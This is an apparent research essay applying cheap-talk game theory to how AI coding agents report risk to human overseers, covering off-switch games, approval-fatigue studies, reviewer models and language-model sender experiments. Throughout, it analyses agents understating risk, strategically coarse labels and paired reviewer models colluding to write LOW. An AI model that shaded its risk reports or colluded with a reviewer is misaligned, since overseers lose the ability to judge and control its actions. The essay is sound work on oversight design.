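Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot whose goal is to satisfy its human's preferences, though it is uncertain what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows the action's value U, either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to both if it goes ahead, and a shutdown is worth 0.

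Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because a rational human stops the action only if U is negative. The paper's main theorem is that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The result changes if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly in a fraction e of cases, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 9 − 11e, and the robot should act without asking once e exceeds about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model mistakes as more likely when less is at stake. They find that a robot has less reason to wait when it is surer of what the human wants and the human is more error-prone. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied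 toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

The human in that game already knows everything relevant, so the robot has nothing to report. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each party information that the other lacks. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. The agent knows only whether the code for the job is of the legacy or the modern type. Running the code is worth the following to both:

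| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the agent always asks but can't tell the human which code it has, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so asking works as a one-bit message.

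With two labels, "legacy" and "modern", the agent can say which kind of code it sees and always ask. The human will then allow only the two combinations that work, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that extra messages never lower the best payoff that parties with the same goals can reach, since the parties can ignore any message. Once the agent has enough messages to report everything it has observed, it loses nothing by always asking.

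With fewer messages than that, adding one can make the agent ask less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message takes the agent from always asking to almost never asking, even though both parties gain from the change. So an agent that asks less often after its form gets more levels may still share the overseer's goals.

### Approval fatigue

Even a detailed and honest report is useless if the overseer has stopped reading. People who face many permission prompts pay less and less attention to them, an effect called approval fatigue. Once they respond to every prompt with the same click, the number of labels hardly matters.

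Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct measurement. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

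These figures warrant caution. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may explain part of the decline. And Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a 17% refusal rate early in the session is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous, so fatigue can't be the whole problem.

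In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to examine some requests.

Survey results are similar, although people may overstate their own care. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, and let them choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so people may still read the prompts that look dangerous.

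Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review actions closely.

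The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, similarly warn that an approval prompt can look like supervision even when the user can't tell what the agent is doing.

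A tired overseer mostly says yes. The error-prone human in the Off-Switch Game example also allowed bad actions, but blocked good ones too, which gave the robot a reason not to ask. If that human instead allowed every good action and caught 13.6% of the bad ones, asking would be worth 7.27, compared with 7 for acting at once and 9 for asking an attentive human. The robot should still ask, but only if the burden of asking is less than 0.27.

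Showing people fewer prompts may not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked unrequested actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower than the group that approved each action.

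Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. They saw so few prompts that fatigue probably doesn't explain this. Perhaps people who have set rules feel they have already dealt with the danger, or perhaps the actions looked reasonable. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why.

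### How to tell the causes apart in logs

To find out why reports are coarse, an overseer needs more than a count of labels. The logs should record each label, the response to it and a later estimate of the action's risk, for example from a specialist who examines a random sample. The patterns to look for are these:

| Cause | Do responses differ between labels? | What happens if the form gets more levels? |
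|---|---|---|
| The agent wants less caution | Yes | The extra levels go unused or duplicate others |
| The form or channel has too few messages | Yes | The extra levels separate risks more finely |
| The overseer has stopped reading | Hardly at all | Responses stay the same |

A developer can test the entries in the last column by randomly assigning the agent to use the short form for some tasks and the long form for others. To test for fatigue, the developer can place a harmless imitation of a dangerous prompt at a random point in each session and check whether people miss it more often when it appears later. Random placement also addresses the problem that people who click quickly see more prompts.

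If the overseer does read the labels, the logs can also give an estimate of the bias. The condition that fixed the cuts says that the agent switches labels where its preferred response is halfway between the responses to the two labels. So if the agent switches from LOW to HIGH at risk t, and those labels bring responses y₁ and y₂, then

b = t − (y₁ + y₂)/2.

In the example with a cut at 0.74, the overseer would want 18.5 hours of testing for a risk at the cut. The labels LOW and HIGH lead to 9.25 and 21.75 hours, which average 15.5. That average is three hours below 18.5, and the gap equals the bias. If the agent shared the overseer's goals, the gap would be zero. Unlike the 4b rule, this formula doesn't need all risks to be equally likely, though it does assume squared losses and an agent that chooses its labels with the overseer's response in mind.

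An agent can get a positive result even if it doesn't prefer less caution. An agent that consistently underestimates risk will also switch to HIGH too late, and one that follows written definitions, such as OpenHands' rule that deletions are HIGH, will switch wherever those definitions set the boundary. Running the same actions where a HIGH label brings no extra testing would help separate these causes. A strategic agent would then have less reason to understate risk, while mistaken beliefs and written definitions would have the same effect as before.

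The cells are also easy to miscount. Hasani Balyani and colleagues sort the cases by their true state and fit a staircase to the responses, with a penalty for each extra step. Their original penalty was so heavy that the method could never find more than two steps, even in perfect data with seven. They now test the method on artificial senders first. It has to recover the right number of cells, to within one, when the sender uses a known partition, and find a single cell when the messages are random.

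## What an agent that always wants approval can still say credibly

An agent trained only to finish tasks might want every action approved, whatever the risk. Economists call such preferences state-independent, because the agent's payoff depends on what the overseer does and not on the facts. The overseer learns nothing useful when this agent says how risky an action is, but may be able to believe it when it says which of two actions is riskier.

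### Why its risk labels are worthless

Suppose one label, say LOW, made approval more likely than another. The agent wants approval however risky the action is, so it would never use the other label. Every label it does use must therefore give the same chance of approval, p.

If p is 0 or 1, the overseer makes the same decision whatever the label. If p is between 0 and 1, the overseer must be indifferent between approving and blocking after every label, so the average risk after each label is exactly H. The overseer then gains nothing on average, just as if it blocked everything. In either case, the overseer does no better than with no report.

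An agent might label its actions honestly if the overseer approves everything, because the labels then have no effect on approval. The agent would stop labelling honestly once the overseer started blocking actions labelled HIGH.

Letting the overseer vary its response, such as the hours of testing it requires, doesn't make the agent's risk labels more credible. An agent that always wants less testing picks whichever label brings the fewest hours, so every label it uses must bring the same number. Uncertainty about the overseer's tolerance for risk doesn't help either, because the label with the lowest average risk still has the best chance of approval.

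Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show when a sender with state-independent preferences can gain from talking. Their test starts with a sender that faithfully follows a reporting rule, even when another message would suit it better. If the worst message for the sender under that rule still gives it a higher payoff than silence would, then there is an equilibrium in which the sender gets that worst message's payoff. The sender reaches this equilibrium by making its more favourable messages less informative until they give it no higher a payoff than the worst one.

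A single risk fails this test. Suppose the average risk is 0.5 and H = 0.4, so without a report the overseer blocks the action. Under any reporting rule, the average risks after each possible message must average out to 0.5. At least one message therefore leaves the risk at 0.5 or more, and after that message the overseer blocks the action. With two plans, however, a message that raises the average risk of one can lower that of the other.

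### Naming the safer plan

Suppose the agent can carry out a migration in two ways. Plan A changes the tables in place, and plan B copies the data into new tables and then switches over. Their risks are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The overseer has H = 0.4 and will approve at most one plan. Without a report, the overseer expects a risk of 0.5 from each plan and blocks both.

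Now let the agent name the safer plan. The chance that both risks exceed x is (1 − x)², so the average risk of the safer plan is

∫₀¹ (1 − x)² dx = 1/3.

This is below 0.4, so the overseer approves the named plan and gains 0.067 on average. The agent gets approval whichever plan it names, so it has no reason to name the wrong one.

The agent also has no reason to name the right plan, except that the overseer expects it to. It never says that both plans are too dangerous, although both risks exceed 0.4 in 36% of cases. A fully informed overseer would gain 0.139, about twice as much as one who relies on the agent.

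In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh use the same idea to explain why a customer can believe a seller who only wants to make a sale. In their example, the seller doesn't know how good a product must be before the customer will buy it. Saying which of two products is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Lipnowski and Ravid show that no other cheap talk would be better for either the seller or the customer when the products look alike beforehand and the seller doesn't care which one sells.

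The recommendation is more useful when the agent chooses from more plans. The safest of n plans has an average risk of 1/(n + 1), so an overseer with H = 0.05 would need at least 19 plans. But a coding agent usually writes the plans itself, and if it pads the list with plans that are sure to fail, being the safest on the list means very little. The overseer needs alternatives that the agent didn't pick because they were bad.

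### When the agent has a favourite

Suppose plan B is less work, and the agent values approval of B at 1.25 and approval of A at 1. If the overseer accepted every recommendation, the agent would always name B. The average risk of B would be 0.5 again, and an overseer who didn't know about the preference would lose 0.1 per decision, so blocking everything would be better.

Some communication is still possible if the overseer does know. Lipnowski and Ravid's method has the agent name B whenever B is safer, and also in a quarter of the cases where A is safer. The average risk of B after a recommendation is then

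(1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3) / (1 + 1/4) = 0.4.

The overseer is now indifferent between approving and rejecting B, so it can approve B four times out of five. Naming B is then worth 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 to the agent, the same as naming A. The overseer gains only when the agent recommends A, and its average gain falls from 0.067 to 0.025.

In this equilibrium the overseer loses just as much even if the agent's preference for B is tiny. The overseer must sometimes refuse B to keep the agent from always naming it, but will refuse only if B's average risk has risen to 0.4. The agent could leave the overseer with as much as 0.061 by misranking cases where the error does less harm, but an agent that cares only about approval has no reason to.

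A small preference does less damage if the agent doesn't know exactly how much risk the overseer will accept. Suppose the agent considers every value of H between 0 and 1 equally likely. If it values B 10% more than A, it can name B unless A is safer by more than about ten percentage points. The action it names then has an average risk of 0.36 if it is B and 0.30 if it is A. Because of this higher risk, the overseer is less likely to approve B, which cancels the agent's extra reward for it.

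Even an agent with no favourite may distort its recommendation if the plans look different in advance. Suppose everyone knows that B's risk is at least 0.15, while A's can be as low as zero, and H is again 0.4. If the agent always named the safer plan, B's average risk when named would be 0.43, and the overseer would refuse it. The agent would then have to name A to get anything approved. In one equilibrium, it names B only when B is safer by at least ten percentage points. B's average risk when named is then 0.40, and the overseer accepts either recommendation. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che et al.) finds that advisers distort their recommendations in this way even when they agree with the decision-maker about which option is best.

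### Comparing two dangers of one action

An agent with only one plan can still compare that plan's dangers. Suppose a migration might lose data or take the website down, and the probabilities of these two dangers are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For each danger, the overseer orders testing equal to 25 hours times the danger's estimated probability. The agent wants the total hours to be as low as possible.

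With no report, the overseer orders 12.5 hours for each danger. If the agent says which danger is greater, the overseer orders 16.7 hours for that one and 8.3 for the other. The total is 25 hours either way, so the agent has nothing to gain by lying. The report reduces the overseer's total squared error for the two dangers from 0.167 to 0.111.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some informative comparison is possible for any sender whose preferences are known, state-independent and continuous in the receiver's estimates. With two risks, each possible pair of values is a point in a square. A straight line through the centre divides the square, and the agent says which side the true pair lies on. For most lines, the agent would rather the overseer believed one side than the other. Turning the line by half a circle swaps the two sides, which reverses the agent's preference. The preference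 changes continuously as the line turns, so at some angle the agent must be indifferent between the two sides.

When the agent cares only about the total number of hours, the overseer can keep subdividing the square. The agent can then reveal almost everything about how the danger is split between data loss and downtime. But the agent can never change the overseer's estimate of the total, because it would always push that estimate down.

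Whether the agent wants to say which of two dangers is greater depends on who must approve. Suppose a database administrator judges the danger to the data, an operations engineer judges the danger of downtime, and each has a tolerance equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both must approve, the agent's chance of approval is 25% when it says nothing and 22% when it says which danger is greater. If one approval is enough, the comparison raises its chance from 75% to 78%. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find the same pattern in jury trials that require unanimity. A defence lawyer, who needs to win over only some of the jurors, gains from conceding one point to strengthen another, while a prosecutor would do better to say nothing.

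### Asking a second agent with the same bias

An overseer can also ask a second model to review the first one's command. Suppose both models know the risk, always want approval, and report separately, and the overseer acts on the more alarming report, as OpenHands' ensemble of analyzers does. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium. If one model truthfully writes HIGH, the other can't get the action approved by writing LOW, so it gains nothing by lying. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) proves that two senders biased in the same direction can always reveal everything in this way, however large their biases.

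Relying on this would be unwise. Writing LOW is never worse than writing HIGH for either model, and it is better whenever the other model also writes LOW. If the reviewer misses one danger in a thousand, the first model should write LOW every time. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) shows more generally that when there is only one scale, full revelation by two experts breaks down if there is even a tiny chance that they make mistakes. It is also an equilibrium for both models to always write LOW, and they prefer this equilibrium and can reach it without a secret agreement.

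If a reviewer sees the first model's label before giving its own, the first model can understate the risk a little, and a reviewer that also wants less testing has an incentive to repeat that label. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied two experts who report one after the other and found that no equilibrium reveals all of their information. They also found that if both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker never benefits from consulting both.

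In Krishna and Morgan's model, if two experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. But those experts want different decisions depending on the facts. Suppose instead that an agent always wants approval and a critic always wants to block, whatever the risk. Any increase in the chance of approval helps the agent exactly as much as it hurts the critic, so they play the same zero-sum game at every level of risk. That game has only one value, so approval is equally likely for safe and dangerous actions. A critic can therefore help only if it wants some actions to go ahead.

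### Asking each agent about a different danger

Two agents with different biases can be much more useful when there is more than one kind of risk. Battaglini (2002) proves that several experts can then typically reveal everything, however large their conflict with the decision-maker.

Suppose the first model wants three hours less data testing than the overseer but agrees about downtime testing, while the reviewer wants three hours less downtime testing but agrees about data testing. The overseer asks the first model only about downtime and the reviewer only about data loss. Each agrees with the overseer on the question it is asked, so each tells the truth. The overseer can use Battaglini's method to find such questions for other pairs of biases too, as long as the biases don't lie along the same line. The biases of two copies of one model probably would.

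The range of possible risks also matters. Battaglini's result allows risks to take any value, but probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Ambrus and Takahashi point out that with such limits, two advisers' reports may contradict each other, and the overseer needs a way to respond that neither adviser likes. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser favors education and the other favors the military. If their reports add up to more than the budget, the policymaker can deter both by giving everything to healthcare. When the advisers' biases are large and no such response exists, full revelation is impossible.

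Collusion is a more serious worry for an overseer. In the testing example, honest reports leave each model three hours from its preferred amount of data or downtime testing, for a squared loss of 9. If each understates the danger it reports on by one hour, its loss falls to 2² + 1² = 5. Each would do better still by telling the truth while the other lied, so collusion depends on each trusting the other to lie too. Copies of the same model may manage this more easily than different models would, since each can expect the other to reason as it does.

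### Competition between misaligned models

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a user can do well with several AI models when none of them shares the user's goals. They require some weighted average of the models' objectives to come close to the user's own. If u is the user's payoff and U₁, …, Uₖ are the models' payoffs, there must be weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

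|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. The number ε measures how far the best average is from the user's objective.

One example is a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model's objective includes patients' recovery but also favours its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, averaging the objectives cancels the preferences for particular drugs and leaves the doctor's own goal, which is patients' recovery.

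Suppose also that a perfectly aligned model could tell the user the best action, and that each of the actual models could too. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user then gets within 2ε of what the perfectly aligned model would provide. If any one model switched to telling the user everything, the user would take the best action. In equilibrium no model gains by switching, so the switch can't raise the weighted average of their payoffs. That average is nearly the user's own payoff, so the user can't have much left to gain.

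In the approve-or-block case, the condition holds exactly when the models' tolerances lie on both sides of the overseer's tolerance, H. If H is 0.3, for example, models with tolerances of 0.1 and 0.5 average to exactly H. If every model has a higher tolerance than the overseer, the best average is the model with the lowest tolerance, A. Its ε is (A − H)/2, so the theorem guarantees the overseer a payoff only to within A − H. If every model wants approval regardless of risk, so does any average of them, so competition can't cancel that shared preference, though it can cancel the models' preferences for different plans.

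To test whether such averages exist, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood in for a human's values. They used 100 reworded versions of the prompt as the misaligned models. The best weighted average was much closer to the "human" judgments than any single version. They found the same with film ratings and opinion poll answers. But rewording a prompt tends to produce scattered errors, which are the easiest to average out, whereas coding agents trained to complete tasks may all err in the same direction, towards going ahead.

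The theorem also assumes that each company commits to how its model will converse before the particular case arises, so it isn't about cheap talk. It covers only what one company could gain if it alone changed its model, and therefore doesn't rule out several companies agreeing to withhold the same information.

A reviewer may also know less than the agent it reviews, whereas the results about second opinions assume that both know the risk. A reviewer that sees only `prisma migrate diff` and an address may not know that the address belongs to the live database. If it has to rely on the first agent to learn this, it is in the same position as the overseer, and an agent that always wants approval will tell it whatever gets the command approved.

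## How people and language models report when honesty costs them

For most levels of disagreement between agent and overseer, the theory allows several equilibria, and babbling is always one of them. To interpret a real agent's labels, an overseer needs a reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another, and evidence that real senders play equilibria at all. But people and language models both tend to reveal more than they would in any equilibrium.

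### Why babbling is hard to rule out

Game theorists often rule out an implausible equilibrium by asking how the players would react to an unexpected move. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) explains why this doesn't work for cheap talk. Because messages don't directly affect payoffs, a babbling agent can use every label at random, and then no label is unexpected.

The parties may not settle on the most informative equilibrium, even though both do better in it on average, because an agent that already knows the risk may prefer babbling. For example, the earlier agent wants three hours less testing than its overseer (b = 0.12). If the risk is 0.62, it wants 12.5 hours, which is exactly what babbling gives it. With the labels LOW and HIGH, it would get 9.25 hours.

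In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), Farrell assumed that the parties share a language and that the sender can always say something new in it. Suppose the agent and overseer are in a babbling equilibrium, where the overseer ignores the labels and orders 12.5 hours for everything. The agent then writes, "The risk is above 0.83." An overseer who believed this would order 22.8 hours. Only an agent whose risk is above 0.83 prefers 22.8 hours to 12.5, so the overseer has good reason to believe the message. Farrell calls an equilibrium neologism-proof if no credible new message of this kind exists, so the babbling equilibrium is not neologism-proof.

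The two-label equilibrium also fails this test. The agent could write, "The risk is below 0.41," which would bring 5.1 hours if the overseer believed it. Agents prefer this to the 9.25 hours for LOW exactly when their risk is below 0.41. No equilibrium with three labels exists at this bias, so no equilibrium passes. According to Chen and colleagues, the same happens in the standard example whenever it has more than one equilibrium outcome.

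The idea still has some predictive value. *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) found that people played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. The credibility of the new message also helped predict how senders departed from an equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker test called "no incentive to separate". It applies only to the agent that no other agent wants to be mistaken for. In the testing example, this is the agent whose migration is certain to do harm. It must do at least as well in the equilibrium as it would if the overseer knew its risk. Under babbling, it wants 22 hours of testing but gets 12.5, so it would prefer that the overseer knew its risk and gave it 25. With two labels, it gets 21.75 hours and would not gain from the overseer knowing. In the standard example, only the equilibrium with the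 most labels passes the test.

The main justification for the test comes from adding a little honesty to the model. One version adds a small chance that the agent always tells the truth and a small chance that the overseer takes every report literally. Another adds a small penalty for lying. As these departures from pure cheap talk shrink to zero, the equilibria approach ones that pass the test. The proofs cover only equilibria in which a higher risk never leads to a lower report. Babbling also fails if a dangerous agent can prove that its action is at least as risky as it is, for example by handing over the log of a failed trial run.

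*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar restriction and finds that two parties who keep adjusting to each other's strategies also end up at a single informative equilibrium. These results give decent reason to expect informative labels from an agent with some preference for telling the truth, but they don't show that its labels will follow the cells the theory predicts.

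### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, paired up subjects as senders and receivers. The sender saw a number s, which was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a message naming one or more of these numbers. The receiver then chose an action a from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4 points, and the sender earned 110 − 10|s + d − a|^1.4, so the sender wanted an action d higher than the receiver did. (Senders in most of these experiments want a higher response, whereas the agent in the testing example wants a lower one. The logic is the same in both directions.)

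| Disagreement d | Most informative equilibrium | Predicted correlation between number and action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The sender reveals every number | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | Two cells: 1–3 and 5–9 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Two cells: 1 and 3–9 | 0.71 |
| 4 | Babbling only | 0 |

As the theory predicts, senders revealed less when d was larger, and receivers relied on them less. Average earnings were also close to the predictions. But at d = 4, where the theory predicts that messages carry no information, both the messages and the receivers' actions were clearly related to the truth. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication. It persisted when they changed the payoffs, restricted the messages or gave the sender only a noisy view of the number. A session of 31 rounds showed no clear movement towards equilibrium.

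The message "5" at d = 4 shows how this came about. When senders sent it, the true number was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, 7 in 6% and 9 in 5%. Senders whose true number was 5 were telling the truth, while those whose true number was 1 were naming the action they wanted, which was 5.

A receiver facing this mixture should subtract only part of the bias. Under the experiment's payoff formula, the best choice after this message is 3, which earns 80 points on average. Believing the message and choosing 5 would earn 70, and subtracting the full bias of four and choosing 1 would earn 69.

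Cai and Wang explain most of their data by supposing that people reason only a step or two ahead. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe them. Slightly more sophisticated senders exploit believers by naming the action they want, and slightly more sophisticated receivers correct for this by subtracting d. About three-quarters of the subjects fitted one of the types in this scheme. Random pairing produced both good and bad matches, which may be why average earnings were close to equilibrium even though individual behaviour was not.

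Later work has found the same pattern. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects in both the five-number game and a simpler three-number version. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, cite two findings from a 2020 survey of 25 years of experiments: subjects transmit less information as preferences diverge, but there is little or no sign of the cells that the theory predicts.

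### Programs that learn inside the game

Human subjects' past experience of conversation can affect how they behave in an experiment. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) removed that influence by training two simple programs, a sender and a receiver, from scratch. The sender kept a table with the estimated value of every message in each of six states, and the receiver kept a similar table of actions for each message. Each program usually chose what had worked best so far and sometimes experimented, less often as training went on. Their behavior typically stabilized in under a million rounds. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias.

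Most pairs reached an equilibrium, almost always one in which the sender groups neighbouring states together. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. At smaller biases they often did worse than they could have. Revealing every state is an equilibrium in this game up to a bias of 0.1, but the programs revealed every state only when the bias was close to zero. When Condorelli and Furlan gave the sender nine messages for its six states, it learned to avoid the redundant ones, as the theory predicts for a risk form with too many levels.

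Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, got a different result with a similar sender. Their receiver always knows the sender's current reporting rule and responds optimally to it, rather than learning by trial and error, and the sender never stops experimenting. When the sender has no bias, it can start with messages that carry no information and still learn to communicate, and any policy it settles on achieves at least 98% of the possible gain in their main setting.

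Calvano and colleagues prove that a biased sender never settles on a rule. In their simulations, it uses a single message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold it reveals almost everything, but it keeps switching to the message for the next state up, so every message gradually changes its meaning. Both parties still do better than in the best equilibrium. An overseer of such an agent could learn a lot from its reports, but only with an up-to-date record of what each one means.

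### Eight language models as senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues, whose partitions were used earlier for comparison, tested eight language models in the role of sender. Four were ordinary chat models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B), and four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3).

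Each prompt gave the model a state between 0 and 1, to six decimal places, along with the model's own bias and usually both parties' payoffs. The model then sent one short message. There were three versions of the prompt: a neutral one, one that told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one that stressed honesty. The experiment used 200 states for each combination of model, prompt and bias, and produced 39,569 messages, including some later additions.

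To measure how much the messages revealed, Hasani Balyani and colleagues sorted the states into 20 equal ranges and calculated what share of the uncertainty about the range a message removed. A share of 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling. The averages below leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Most that equilibrium allows | Average of the models |
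|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed somewhat less information as the bias grew, but always far more than the theory allows. They hardly ever gave ranges and typically wrote a single number, the true state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. In the testing example, adding the bias corresponds to understating every risk by b. The models reported in almost the same way when prompted to be honest as when prompted to get the highest payoff.

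A further test checked whether the models could play the equilibrium when the prompt told them that it consists of intervals and how many there are. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The four chat models almost never did.

It is less clear whether the reasoning models calculated the intervals. As a check, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave them a number of intervals too large for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored this number and stated the true partition in up to 35% of messages. The other models almost never did, and GPT-5.5 mostly used the false number, sending labels such as "Interval 9". The formula for the intervals is standard, so the models may have remembered it.

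The first analysis of these messages was badly wrong. The software that played the receiver took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the true states. This worked while the messages were plain decimals. But once the models were told about intervals, the software read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80% of its messages, yet the software classified it as a sender that used only two intervals. Another version of the software relied on a general numerical summary of each text. It couldn't recover the value of a written number and classified nearly full revelation as babbling.

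Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected the receiver and added a check that searches the raw text for correct intervals without using a fitted model. A developer analysing an agent's risk reports could easily make the same mistake, because agents freely mix labels, figures and sentences.

### Why vagueness would not have paid

This experiment can't show that the models prefer honesty, although their openness looks like such a preference. The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned what each message meant from the logged messages. If a model always added 0.12, the procedure subtracted it and recovered the true state. The model then lost 0.014, compared with 0.050 in the two-cell equilibrium, the same losses as in the testing example. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that the sender would have done worse by playing the equilibrium. When the prompt gave the number of intervals,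 the models' own losses rose in 29 of 32 cases.

At least for a single message, a sender could do better than either strategy by adding 0.24, which gets exactly the response it wants from a receiver that subtracts 0.12. The models couldn't discover this because each message was a separate game and they never saw how the receiver responded. The experiment therefore shows what language models do when told about a conflict of interest, but not what they would do after being trained on the consequences.

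It isn't clear that the models lied. The prompts asked them for one short message and told them that the receiver would choose a number after reading it. A bare "0.52" could be a false statement about the state or a recommendation to the receiver. Cai and Wang's more sophisticated senders made such recommendations by naming the action they wanted.

### Lying costs and credulous overseers

Two simple changes to the theory produce exaggeration like this. The overseer may be credulous, meaning they take the reported figure at face value. The agent may also have a lying cost, a loss from making a false statement however the overseer responds. This might be guilt in a person, or a disposition from being trained to be honest in a language model. Chen and colleagues study both changes, drawing on separate models by Chen and by Kartik.

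The testing example shows how the two interact. Suppose the agent understates the risk by x and bears a lying cost of kx², where k measures how much it minds. If the overseer is credulous, the agent's total loss is

(b − x)² + kx²,

which is smallest at x = b/(1 + k). An agent with no lying cost shifts its report by exactly b, as the language models did. One with k = 1 goes only half as far.

Now suppose the overseer expects an understatement of s and adds it back. The agent's loss becomes (b + s − x)² + kx², which is smallest at x = (b + s)/(1 + k). In equilibrium the overseer's expectation is correct, so s = x, and therefore

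x = b/k.

Here are the results for a disagreement of three hours:

| Lying cost k | Understatement to a credulous overseer | Understatement to an overseer who corrects for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| 1 | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 0.1 | 2.7 hours | 30 hours |
| 0 | 3 hours | No limit |

When an overseer corrects the agent's figures, the agent exaggerates more to offset the correction. The overseer can still recover the exact risk, because every report is off by the same known amount. So when lying has a downside for the agent, its reports can be precise despite a conflict of interest, which was impossible with pure cheap talk.

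The last column assumes that the scale has no minimum or maximum. In practice, an agent can't report a risk below zero or understate a risk by 30 hours on a 25-hour scale. When the lying cost is small, agents with very different low risks will all report the minimum, and the overseer can't tell them apart. Chen and colleagues note that this bunching occurs in both models they draw on. With almost no lying cost, most of the scale may bunch together, which brings back the coarse labels of the original theory.

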